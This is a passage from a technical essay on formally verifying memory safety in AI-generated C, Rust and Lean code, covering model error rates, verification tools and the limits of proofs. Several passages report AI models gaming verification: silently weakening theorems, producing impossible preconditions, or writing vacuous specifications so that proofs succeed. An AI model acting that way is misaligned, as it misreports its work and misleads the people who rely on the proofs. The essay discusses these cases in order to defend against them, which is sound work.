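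The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have started verifying programs for x86, the processor family used in most desktop computers and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux. OSS-Verify used a simpler library, musl. By comparison, a plain C program on x86 with glibc executes around ten times as many distinct instructions before it reaches its `main` function. The string-comparison routine has 316 instructions in the version Leip's team had to handle, against 14 in musl's version for RISC-V.

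The Zellic theorem states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. This rules out memory errors that crash the program after that point, but it may not rule out silent ones that don't affect the outcome. So this theorem too falls short of full memory safety, at least as Leip describes it. It also allows a crash during glibc's start-up and assumes one particular model of processor.

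### Bounded inputs make the question decidable

The undecidability results for entailment and memory safety assume unlimited memory, so they don't apply to OSS-Verify, which limits both memory and input. In principle, an algorithm could explore every state an OSS-Verify program can reach and check for crashes and infinite loops.

If n can grow without limit, the memory safety of the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture and then frees a block twice depends on the conjecture. If n is an unsigned 64-bit integer, it eventually passes its maximum and returns to 0, which isn't the sum of two primes. The loop then ends and the program frees the block twice, whether or not the conjecture is true. This is easy to work out, but finding it by running the program could take 2⁶³ passes through the loop, or nearly 300 years at a billion passes per second.

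Exhaustive search is even less practical for OSS-Verify, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof has to treat nearly all of them together, and a loop that reads the input needs an invariant that covers every pass, much as it would without the limit. The limit simplifies some arithmetic. For example, a 32-bit counter that goes up once per input byte cannot overflow. Raising the limit requires generating a new theorem and repeating the proof.

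The main obstacles to verifying larger programs are therefore size, cost and the work people must do to review the results. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each exposes more than 2,000 functions. An agent might well have produced a harness for them, but it would have been too large for anyone to review properly.

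## Can AI systems be made to write code that is easy to verify?

Many programs can do the same job, and some have much easier proofs than others. The author of new code can choose among them, while a verifier for existing code has to handle whatever the programmer wrote. A developer can therefore tell a language model to use only data structures that the verifier handles well, and to rewrite any function whose proof fails. Without such instructions, models write C and C++ code with many memory errors, though not always more than people do.

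### How many memory errors do models make?

Published error rates range from a few per cent to more than half, largely because researchers detect errors in different ways. The firmest evidence comes from running the code. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write C++ solutions to 851 programming-contest problems and compared them with human solutions. They compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which OSS-Verify also uses, and ran them on each problem's public test inputs, if it had any. The sanitizers reported an error in 9.3% of the compiled AI programs and 2.6% of the human ones. The table gives the rates for some kinds of error, per 100 compiled programs.

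| Error | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow or invalid shift | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Use of a null pointer | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Use after free | 0.06 | 0.06 |

About half of the errors in the AI programs are integer overflows, which are not memory errors in themselves. The comparison also favours people, because the contest's judges had already accepted the human solutions. 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human ones. After adjusting for this, Mahmud and colleagues still estimate that the odds of an error are about twice as high for AI code. Among programs that passed every test, though, 1.8% of the AI programs had errors, against 3.6% of the human ones. Those AI programs are a small group and may be solutions to the easier problems.

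In the same study, ESBMC, a bounded model checker, gave the opposite ordering. It reported errors in 56.9% of the AI programs it could decide and 60.1% of the human ones. ESBMC considers every possible input, including those the contest rules out, and most of its reports concern integer overflow.

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, had GPT-3.5 write 112,000 C programs, and ESBMC found errors in 51% of them. One of their examples adds two numbers that the user types in, and the sum can overflow. The study had no human programs for comparison, but *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development and uses, describes the defects in such AI programs as similar in kind to those in human code.

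Static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the code, reports more problems in C written by people than in C written by models. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 280,518 C functions from open-source projects and had three models write each function again from its documentation. Semgrep, a static analyser, reported 13,565 high-severity problems in the human functions and between 5,941 and 11,491 in each model's, mainly because the models' code had fewer patterns that suggest buffer overflows. But the models' functions were about half as long, probably because they left out error handling and unusual cases, and the study did not test whether they worked. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.8, whose functions are closer to human length. On 200 C tasks chosen for their difficulty, 14% of its answers had a high-severity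 problem, compared with 15% of the human ones.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, classify 67% of seven models' answers to memory-allocation prompts as vulnerable, a much more alarming figure. The typical problem is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` with no check that the multiplication can overflow. Their tool, made by a company they founded, uses an SMT solver to find a 32-bit n that makes a 32-bit product overflow. This doesn't show that n can have that value when the program runs. On a 64-bit machine, the product normally has 64 bits, so no positive 32-bit n can make it overflow.

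Two benchmarks test agents inside large C and C++ projects, at places where a programmer once introduced a vulnerability. For *SecRepoBench*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025) removed part of a function, had agents fill the gap, and ran the project's own tests and an input that had crashed the original faulty code. The best agent wrote correct code in 76% of 318 tasks, and correct code that did not crash on that input in 54%. For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) set 105 larger tasks that can require changes to several files. The best agent's code was correct in 47% of these tasks, and correct with no security findings in 24%. Some of the findings came from Semgrep, and about half of the Semgrep alarms that Chen and colleagues checked by hand, in a sample, were false. Neither benchmark's rates apply to ordinary code, because every task was chosen from a place where a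 programmer had already made a security mistake.

The newest model in any of these studies is Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Later models may make fewer mistakes, but a developer still needs a way to find the functions that contain them.

### Choosing programs with easy proofs

Consider again the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and then frees x twice. A verifier that received this program would have to settle the conjecture. An author who only wants a safe program can change the ending:

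```
free(x);
x = NULL;
free(x);
```

In C, freeing a null pointer does nothing, so the new program is safe whether or not the conjecture is true.

Undecidability is less of a problem for a code generator, which needs only one good program for each task and can avoid programs that are hard to analyse. It could, for example, use only predicates from a class for which entailment is decidable. It would still have to write loop invariants, but it could write them along with the loops instead of inferring them afterwards from someone else's code.

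A decidable class also makes failures more informative. A failed proof search leaves open whether the entailment holds, but a "no" from a decision procedure proves that it is false, so the model has to change the code or the annotations. The procedure has to finish in a reasonable time, which favours the smaller classes with efficient algorithms.

Asking a model for secure code achieves much less. Blain and Noiseux added security instructions to 50 of their prompts, and the share of flagged answers from five models fell only from 65% to 61%. The share hardly changed for memory allocation. When the models reviewed their own flagged code, however, they recognised the problem in 79% of cases. This suggests that a model can often repair a function once a checker has flagged it.

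The restriction can make a program slower when it needs a structure outside the class. One example is the list of tasks in which each record points to the task it is waiting for. A generator could store that task's number instead of a pointer and keep all the tasks in a search tree. The memory then has the shape of a tree, and an outdated number cannot cause a use after free. But finding one task among a million takes about twenty steps instead of one. Outdated numbers can also still cause bugs in a memory-safe program. If the program gives a finished task's number to a new task, an old reference leads to the wrong record.

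### Recursion instead of loops

*Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs* (Mukherjee and Delaware, 2024) describes SynVer, a system that has a language model write C functions under two restrictions. The model must use recursion instead of loops, because a loop would need an invariant, and it may not introduce helper functions, because a helper function would need its own specification.

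The user supplies a specification in separation logic, the function's name and types, an English description and a few examples. SynVer checks that the model's code compiles and obeys the restrictions, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. A verifier called SepAuto then tries to prove the code correct in Rocq. It leaves any goal it can't prove to the user, who can finish the proof or ask the model for a different program.

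One of Mukherjee and Delaware's examples joins two lists. Let list(x, s) describe a list from x to nil whose cells hold the sequence of values s, and let s·t be the sequence s followed by t. In slightly different notation, the specification is

{list(x, s) * list(y, t)} r = append(x, y) {list(r, s·t)}.

The following code satisfies both the specification and the restrictions:

```
struct node *append(struct node *x, struct node *y) {
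    if (x == NULL) return y;
    x->next = append(x->next, y);
    return x;
}
```

If x is nil, then s is empty, so the list at y is already the right answer. Otherwise s consists of a first value v followed by a shorter sequence s′, and the proof goes like this:

```
{ x ≠ nil ∧ (list(x, s) * list(y, t)) }
    unfold the list at x:
{ x ↦ (v, n) * list(n, s′) * list(y, t) }
m = append(n, y);
{ x ↦ (v, n) * list(m, s′·t) }
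x->next = m;
{ x ↦ (v, m) * list(m, s′·t) }
    fold:
{ list(x, s·t) }
```

For the inner call, the verifier uses the specification of `append` itself, with the cell at x as the frame. Every other step is a single read, write, fold or unfold. `append_tail` does a similar job with a loop, but its proof needs an invariant and an inductive lemma. In the recursive version, the function's own specification serves as the induction hypothesis.

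The values in the specification matter even to someone who cares only about memory safety. Suppose it were just

{ls(x, nil) * ls(y, nil)} r = append(x, y) {ls(r, nil)}.

A function that frees both lists and returns nil would satisfy the specification. A programmer is unlikely to write that by accident, but a system that keeps trying until a proof succeeds might well produce it. SynVer assumes that the user's specification is correct, so the user has to rule out such answers.

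Recursion can also overflow the stack. Each call of `append` waits for the next to finish, so the program needs stack space for every element of the first list. If a call takes 48 bytes, an 8 MB stack, the usual limit on Linux, overflows after about 175,000 elements. The loop has no such limit. The proof doesn't reveal this problem because its formulas describe the heap, not the stack.

Code that experts write for verification has few loops too. Of the nine Rust projects in *VeruSAGE*, three contain no loops and two contain one each. Avoiding helper functions may also have made sense for the models of the time. Li and Song cite a benchmark on which models verified less than 4% of programs with several functions, compared with over 58% on earlier single-function benchmarks. A large program can't realistically avoid helper functions, so the model would have to write a specification for each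 one it introduces.

### Deriving a program from its specification

SuSLik, which Nadia Polikarpova and Ilya Sergey introduced in 2019, generates programs without a language model. It looks for a series of steps that turns a heap satisfying the precondition into one satisfying the postcondition. Each step applies a rule of the logic and may add an instruction to the program, so the finished program comes with a proof.

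Take the specification {ls(x, nil)} freelist(x) {emp}. The derivation starts by unfolding the list into its two cases:

```
x = nil:
    the heap is already empty, so no code is needed
x ≠ nil:
    { x ↦ n * ls(n, nil) }
    n = x->next;
    freelist(n);
    { x ↦ n }
    free(x);
    { emp }
```

The resulting function does nothing if x is nil and otherwise runs the three instructions. This search cannot produce the faulty version, which frees x before reading `x->next`, because no rule allows that read once x has been freed.

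SuSLik also has to rule out a useless solution, a function that satisfies the Hoare triple only because it immediately calls `freelist(x)` again and so runs forever. It therefore allows a recursive call only on a smaller part of the structure, such as the list at n.

A search of this kind has many possible next steps at every point, which makes it impractical for long functions. A language model can write a whole function at once and follow an English description, but the function may be wrong. SynVer therefore has a language model write the code first, then tries to prove it correct.

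### Proof-carrying code

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in 1997 for people who want to run a program from someone they don't trust. The user sets a safety policy, such as which memory the program may access, and the producer ships the program with a proof that it complies. The user's computer derives from the code a formula that must be true for the program to be safe, and a small program checks whether the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the producer's program can run at full speed without further checks. An early application was packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system's kernel to select network traffic.

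The user doesn't have to trust the producer. If someone tampers with the code, the formula changes too, and the checker accepts the altered program only if the proof also shows that it is safe. The producer can't substitute a weaker claim, because the user's computer generates the formula. This guards against language models, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. OSS-Verify has the same safeguard because it generates each theorem from the executable.

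Producing the proofs was always the hard part. Necula and Peter Lee later built a compiler that generated them automatically, but it relied on safety properties that the source language's type system already guaranteed. A language model can attempt proofs that no compiler could produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* proposes that a model write a program and its proof in a language such as Rocq or Lean, a proof assistant check the proof, and a verified compiler translate the program.

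The proofs can be far larger than the programs, as they are in OSS-Verify, so someone who downloads a small library may prefer to let a trusted distributor check the proof once.

### Safe Rust

Rust builds a restriction of this kind into the language. Every block of memory has one owner, and the program frees the block when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the block through references. The compiler makes sure that no reference outlives the block and that, while one reference can change the data, no other can read or change it. Rust gives each owner an exclusive right to its block, much as * keeps each cell in a symbolic heap separate from the others. The programmer writes no invariants or lemmas, and the compiler always reaches an answer.

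The compiler pays for this simplicity by rejecting many good programs. The following code tries to exchange two elements of an array:

```
let p = &mut a[i];
let q = &mut a[j];
std::mem::swap(p, q);
```

If i and j are different, p and q refer to separate memory and the code is harmless. A separation-logic verifier could use that fact, but Rust's compiler doesn't reason about the values of the indices, so it always rejects the code. The programmer can write `a.swap(i, j)` instead. This standard library function checks that both positions exist, then uses an `unsafe` block to exchange the elements. One proof about the function covers every program that calls it.

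This division of labour leaves much less to prove with separation logic than in C, although the proof can also have to cover code outside the `unsafe` blocks. Rust's growable array, for example, stores its length, and unsafe code relies on that length when it reads an element. If an error in ordinary code set the length too high, the unsafe code would read out of bounds. The proof therefore has to cover all the code that can change the length.

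Doubly linked lists and general graphs fit Rust's rules badly, because several pointers lead to the same record. Programmers can use reference counting, which takes time and memory, or refer to records by their positions in an array, which brings back the problem of outdated positions. They can also write unsafe code. To prevent a model from doing so, a developer can add the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to a part of the program, which makes the compiler reject every `unsafe` block there.

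Models can write substantial Rust programs, such as Claude's Python interpreter, and can prove properties of Rust code. In *VeruSAGE*, the best agent completed 83% of 157 proof tasks from an operating system whose code had not been public when the models were trained. But the benchmark leaves out functions that use Verus's special interfaces for unsafe data types, which the benchmark's creators considered extremely complex. Aria's proofs about parts of Rust's standard library are better evidence for unsafe code, though experts had already stated the lemmas to be proved.

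Translating old C code into Rust is harder than writing new Rust. A C function that receives a pointer may use the memory briefly, keep it or free it, and the pointer's type doesn't show which. In safe Rust, the types have to make this clear. *CNnotator* (2026), a paper on the annotation tool from Galois, calls working out how a program manipulates memory one of the biggest challenges in translating C. A mechanical translator can avoid this step by using raw pointers inside `unsafe` blocks, but then a use-after-free bug in the C program remains in the Rust version. The paper mentions C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to make the translated code more natural and symbolic methods to keep it correct.

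### Run-time checks

When a proof fails, a generator can sometimes add a test to the program that makes the proof easy. The loop that walks down two lists of equal length, for example, needs only one more condition:

```
while (x != nil && y != nil) {
    x = x->next;
    y = y->next;
}
```

The test guarantees that both reads are safe, whatever the lengths of the lists. It adds one comparison per pass. Similarly, in safe Rust, if the compiler can't prove that an array index is within bounds, the program compares the index with the array's length at run time.

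Checking for null pointers and array bounds takes little computation because the program already has the necessary information. C has no way to check whether the memory a pointer refers to is still allocated, so detecting a use after free takes extra bookkeeping. AddressSanitizer does this bookkeeping, but it typically makes a program about twice as slow, so developers use it mainly for testing.

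Specifications in separation logic can also serve as run-time checks, as they do in Spec-Agent and CNnotator. A developer who later wants a proof can start from the same specifications.

A failed check usually stops the program. This is reasonable for an image viewer that opens a damaged file, but when a kernel stops, every program on the computer stops with it. A proof is therefore worth more for a kernel than for an image viewer.

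## What can still go wrong in code that has passed?

A proof of memory safety shows that a program meets its specification, given certain assumptions. The program can still misuse memory if the specification covers too little or an assumption is false. The proof assumes that the model of the program and its memory is accurate, and that the allocator, other runtime code, the verifier and the hardware work correctly. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler is correct. The specification and these assumptions make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running program.

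### A precondition that no caller can meet

Suppose a language model writes a function that removes the first cell of a list. The function takes `head`, the start of the list, and `n`, a pointer to the cell. The model gives it the precondition

head = n ∧ (ls(head, nil) * n ↦ −).

This looks reasonable, since there is a list at `head`, there is a cell at `n`, and the two addresses are equal. But no state satisfies the formula. The cell at `n` means that `n` is not nil, so the list is not empty and has a cell at `head`. The * then requires a second, separate cell at the same address. The following triple is therefore valid:

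```
{ head = n ∧ (ls(head, nil) * n ↦ −) }
free(n);
free(n);
n->next = head;
{ emp }
```

The code frees the cell twice and then writes to it, but a sound verifier can still accept it because no state satisfies the precondition, so any body would meet the specification. The precondition should have been head = n ∧ n ≠ nil ∧ ls(head, nil). The verifier would then reject the second `free`.

Verifying a function's callers exposes an impossible precondition. A caller that holds a nonempty list at `a` has only `ls(a, nil)`, and no frame can supply the extra cell that the precondition requires. The caller could have an impossible precondition too, but the chain of callers ends at `main`, which starts with an empty heap. A library has no `main`, so its functions can all pass even if their preconditions are impossible.

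A verifier can also test a precondition by checking whether it entails "false", which is decidable for symbolic heaps. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* develops a more general test for specifications of system designs. It calls a specification inherently vacuous if some simpler specification is equivalent to it, and finds that detecting this is no more complex than simple checks on a specification's quality. The precondition above, for example, is equivalent to the simpler "false". But a precondition can pass such tests and still be useless if the states that satisfy it never occur in the program.

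Models sometimes produce impossible assumptions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

### Specifications that require too little

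A postcondition may guarantee almost nothing even when callers can meet the precondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen in AI-written programs, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the SMT solver Z3. Neither is a separation-logic tool, and the tasks were short programming exercises, so the findings apply more to specifications in general than to heap memory.

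In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 followed a published method for writing verified programs in Dafny and translating them into Python. It made ten attempts at each exercise. The last two columns of the table give shares of the accepted programs.

| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | With a postcondition that refers to the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
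| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had not proved that they gave the right answers. The method may be largely responsible, because the example in its prompt has no postcondition, only tests that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues also caution against treating the last column as the share of meaningful specifications, because a postcondition such as r = 2x can be exactly right without referring to anything in a separate file.

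For memory safety, a missing postcondition does less harm than an impossible precondition, because even a proof of {P} C {true} rules out invalid accesses. If the caller needs to know what memory the function left behind, the caller's proof will fail.

Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. For one set of exercises, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and for another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. The failures could be due to weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests.

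Code can pass verification and still be wrong if its specification is too weak. For example, a function may be meant to return the largest number in a list, while its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies that postcondition, although the correct result is 7.

### Running the specification

A test can catch that mistake. Post2Exe, a method from the benchmark VeriContest, turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. The program should accept only the correct ones. The weak postcondition accepts the wrong answer 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, which shows that it is incomplete.

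Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks, including Post2Exe, to 1,316 programs that VCG had verified and that had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed all the checks. So a program can pass every test and still have a doubtful formal specification.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, ran into empty specifications on a larger scale. They had agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython into Lean and prove facts about the copies. At first they asked for at least one fact per function. The proofs were all correct, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a review passed. A typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes.

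A second agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem. In the file that implements Python's types, none of 142 functions passed the first review, and 135 had passed by the fifth. The same check is useful in separation logic, where the triple {ls(x, nil)} freelist(x) {true} holds even if `freelist` frees nothing. Replacing true with emp rules out that version.

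The xv6 theorem doesn't require any output, so a kernel that hung at start-up could also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich address this by running the kernel in an emulator, where typing a command produces the expected output.

### Who fixes the specification

No algorithm can establish that a specification matches what the user wants, because the user's intent exists only in informal language (Lahiri 2024, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*). A person has to read the specification and decide whether it matches.

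Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of looking for the bug. It helps to lock the theorem before the proof starts so that the agent can't edit it. The Signal proof and OSS-Verify both had this safeguard.

Settling the specification early doesn't correct mistakes already in it. The reviewer also has to notice what is missing, which is harder than checking what is there. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* argues that model-written specifications mostly state obvious properties and leave out subtle ones, such as those concerning failures that depend on concurrency or a series of steps. Asking another model to review the specification only partly helps. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Rust specifications in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

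### A model that differs from the program

A proof about a Lean copy of CPython proves nothing about CPython if the copy is wrong. Andrews and Zhang compare each copy with real Python on at least 50,000 inputs before anyone proves anything about it. They also test each accepted theorem against real Python, and found several that had valid proofs but were false of the real program. In one case, the copy of a function that writes JSON did not allow for a memory request failing, as happens with a 16-terabyte string.

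By November 2026 the project had 18,898 theorems and lemmas and covered 16% of CPython. These don't prove that even the covered code is memory-safe, because the project excludes memory bookkeeping, which it treats as having nothing to check. CPython counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If a function fails to increase the count when it should, CPython can free an object that is still in use, and a theorem about the function's return value can still be true. The project did find some memory errors. About 55 of its 418 bug reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

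SV-COMP's rules also let verifiers assume that allocation succeeds, and in C this can hide a serious bug:

```
p = malloc(8 * n);
p[i] = 1;
```

Suppose a program allocates space for `n` 8-byte numbers with `p = malloc(8*n)` and then writes to `p[i]`, where 0 ≤ `i` < `n` and `8*n` does not overflow. In a model where `malloc` always returns a block of the requested size, the write is safe. On a real machine, a large `n` can make `malloc` fail and return null (address 0). The program then writes to address `8*i`, which may hold other data if an attacker controls `i`.

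Leip's theorem about an x86 program also assumes that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Stating such assumptions lets a user judge whether they hold. If a model of a program is executable, a developer can look for unstated assumptions by giving the model and the program the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This method, called differential fuzzing, can expose differences but can't prove there are none.

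### The allocator and the runtime

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked the program with fuzzers, AddressSanitizer and other tools. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early because it knew the code was verified.

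After about 106 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. But it found a heap buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes, the first 24 of which are for a header. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The block is then too small even for the header, so the first byte of data lands outside it. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares a false size can trigger the bug. When Claude found it in April 2026, it affected every version of Lean 4.

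Claude also found that a false size can make lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The fault is in the code that reads archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

The compression theorem could not have revealed the overflow because it is about Lean functions as mathematical objects, in which arrays have no addresses. The program's memory safety comes from Lean's compiler and runtime, much as a Java program's comes from Java's. A proof about the compiled program would also have to cover the runtime's machine code, so it would fail at the faulty allocation.

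### The compiler

The same C source can behave differently under different compiler options. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software with formal methods, compared C code from an operating-system kernel with a rewrite in Rust by running both on the same inputs. The C code computes the size of an image buffer as

bits per pixel × width × height / 8

in 32-bit signed arithmetic. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits each, the product is 2³², which doesn't fit. The C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens. The kernel's developers use an option that makes the number wrap around, which gives a size of 0 here. The company's test had compiled the code without that option, and the compiler optimised it differently. The difference did not turn out to be an exploitable hole in the kernel, but a proof about this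 code that relied on wraparound would hold for only one of the two builds.

A verified compiler removes most of the risk that compilation will introduce errors. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, is the best-known example. Researchers who tested it with randomly generated programs in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes, but did find some in its front end, which the proof didn't cover.

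Verifying the compiled binary, as OSS-Verify and the xv6 project did, removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the theorem covers only that binary. If the compiler or its options change, somebody has to repeat the proof. Keles considers the remaining trusted base huge, because the models of the processor and of Linux also need checking.

### The verifier

People often rely on more than a proof checker's kernel. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a proof checker is so small that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" it. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the kernel.

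Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a few lines could make Lean accept a bogus proof. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition. It can also compile the expression, run it, and accept the result as an axiom, which is much faster. The security company Trail of Bits found that the two methods disagreed on a function that cuts pieces out of strings. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

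The kernel had checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and for this theorem the list included an extra axiom from the compiled evaluation. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

Axioms can also enter a proof because someone couldn't prove them. The Ethereum Foundation examined published Lean proofs about SP1, a zkVM for certifying program runs. Under one axiom, certain memory-protection checks always succeed. According to a comment beside it, the proof had got stuck on a loop. Under another, an optional protection feature is off. When the feature is on, SP1's constraints no longer ensure that every executed instruction belongs to the loaded program.

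Listing the axioms closes this gap with little effort, provided that someone reads and understands the list. Aria's ban on new axioms and on `Admitted` closes it automatically. Keles reports that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs. Users can guard against a bug in the kernel itself by checking the proof again with an independently written kernel. None of these checks would catch the impossible precondition in the list example, because it is part of the theorem and not an axiom.

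### The hardware

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor behaves like its formal model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model of shared memory allows a core to perform reads out of order, but all cores' writes take effect in one fixed order. RISC-V also permits processors that reorder writes. Suppose one core stores a pointer in memory and then sets a flag, and another core waits for the flag before following the pointer. If the flag becomes visible first, the second core may follow an old pointer to freed memory. Programmers prevent this with an instruction called a fence. Without it, the code could be safe in the model but unsafe on such a processor.

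Leip's proof applies to only one model of x86 processor. This limit matters even if every processor works perfectly, because glibc chooses different versions of its routines for different processors. On another machine, the program may run instructions that the proof doesn't cover.

### Logic errors and leaked secrets

Even if the whole trusted base is correct, a memory-safe program can do serious harm. The following server code uses a single 100-byte buffer for all its users:

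```
n = receive(user, buf, 100);
send(user, buf, 100);
```

Alice sends 100 bytes that include her password. Bob then sends 5 bytes, which overwrite the start of the buffer, and the server sends him all 100, including 95 of Alice's. Every access is inside an allocated block, so neither AddressSanitizer nor a proof of memory safety would catch the leak. The second line should have sent only the n bytes just received.

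This program breaks the general rule that Bob's reply must be the same whatever Alice sent. An ordinary Hoare triple can't express that rule, because the rule compares two executions and a triple describes only one. Proving it requires a different kind of theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich state that their proof doesn't rule out leaks of data between processes.

Other errors break a rule that nobody wrote down. A banking program might check that a transfer is no larger than the sender's balance but not that it is positive. A transfer of −100 then takes money from the recipient. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such errors as logic bugs, which violate a program's implicit rules but rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A verifier can rule out the negative transfer once someone adds the rule to the specification.
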